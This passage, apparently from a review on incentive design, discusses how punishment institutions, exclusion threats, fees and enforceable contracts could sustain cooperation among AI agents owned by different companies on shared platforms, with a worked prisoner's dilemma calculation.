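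Consent may be a bad basis for changing rewards when the agents are not already inclined to cooperate. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted people into cooperative and non-cooperative groups by how they had played an earlier game. When the experimenters imposed an institution with high punishments, both kinds of group generally followed its rules and contributed a lot. Non-cooperative groups that had to develop the institution by voting did not solve the cooperation problem. Two rational players in the prisoner's dilemma would both vote for a fine on defection, but real groups evidently do not always see or trust the gain.

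How enforcers are paid also matters. A review titled *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders promoted cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee and did not profit from punishing. In the Swiss village of Törbel, by contrast, the official kept half of each fine. A share of the fines gives an enforcer a reason to act, but it may also make people doubt that the enforcer is impartial.

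Centralising punishment may achieve little if the enforcer has poor information. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* studies groups whose players had imperfect information about one another over 30 periods. It reports that giving one person all the power to punish ended perverse punishment but did not increase cooperation.

### Agents that belong to different companies

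Yang and colleagues' 2022 paper starts from the prospect that different companies will train agents for their own ends and deploy them in a shared environment. They consider regulating AI directly as difficult as regulating human behaviour, and propose incentives as an indirect alternative. However, outsiders can rarely change such an agent's training reward, instructions or budget. For most of these agents, only the developer can change the training reward, and the owner who deploys the agent decides its instructions and budget.

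A platform on which agents trade or work together can charge for an action, pay for one, publish ratings or exclude an agent. These measures affect the owner's income directly, but they affect the agent's behaviour only if the agent takes them into account or the owner changes the agent. The rules that Tacchetti and colleagues review, such as auctions, suit a platform better than a planner like MetaGrad does, because an operator can set the rules of a market without changing how any agent is trained.

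A platform can exclude agents without any right to fine them, but the threat depends on what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose two agents on a platform play the prisoner's dilemma every round, and the platform permanently excludes any agent that defects. An excluded agent earns $u$ per round elsewhere. If an agent values the next round at $\delta$ times the present one, cooperating is at least as good as defecting once when

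$\dfrac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 4 + \dfrac{\delta u}{1-\delta}$, which simplifies to $\delta \ge \dfrac{1}{4-u}$

If the agent could earn only 1 elsewhere, $\delta$ has to be at least one third. If a rival platform offers 2.5, $\delta$ has to be at least two thirds, and if the rival offers 3, exclusion does not deter the agent. Exclusion also does not deter an agent that can return under a new name, so the platform needs to know who owns each agent.

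Competition between platforms therefore weakens the power to exclude, but it also protects the agents' owners from high fees. If both agents cooperate, a platform could charge each owner an entry fee of up to $3 - u$ per round. If owners could earn only 1 elsewhere, the operator could take almost 2 from each of them, nearly the whole gain from cooperation. A rival offer of 2.5 limits the fee to 0.5. High fees also make cooperation harder to enforce, because an excluded agent loses less. With a fee of 1.5 and earnings of 1 elsewhere, cooperation requires $\delta$ to be at least two thirds, compared with one third without a fee.

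A platform that could inspect agents' algorithms could also promise payments for a strategy instead of a single action. Monderer and Tennenholtz consider an administrator who runs algorithms that users submit. The administrator may not alter them but can read exactly what they do, and can therefore reward even a strategy that acts at random. Such inspection is realistic for short programs. For an agent built on a large neural network, reading the parameters does not reveal in any simple way how it will act, and its developer may refuse to disclose them.

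Charges and payments also work only if agents respond to them. In the 2026 public goods experiments, language models of every size contributed less when they had the option to punish, so a platform that copied an institution that works for humans might get less cooperation. Contracts have done better. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested in 2026 wrote and accepted agreements that changed their payoffs, without any change to their training. A platform could offer such contracts and enforce them in code, as CT-Bench does when it transfers chips automatically.

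The platform's operator would then hold several of the powers that Hurwicz wanted somebody to watch. An operator that earns a percentage of every sale and also decides what counts as collusion could ignore an agreement between sellers to raise prices. Buyers could leave for another platform if there is one. Otherwise, they depend on a regulator with authority over the operator.
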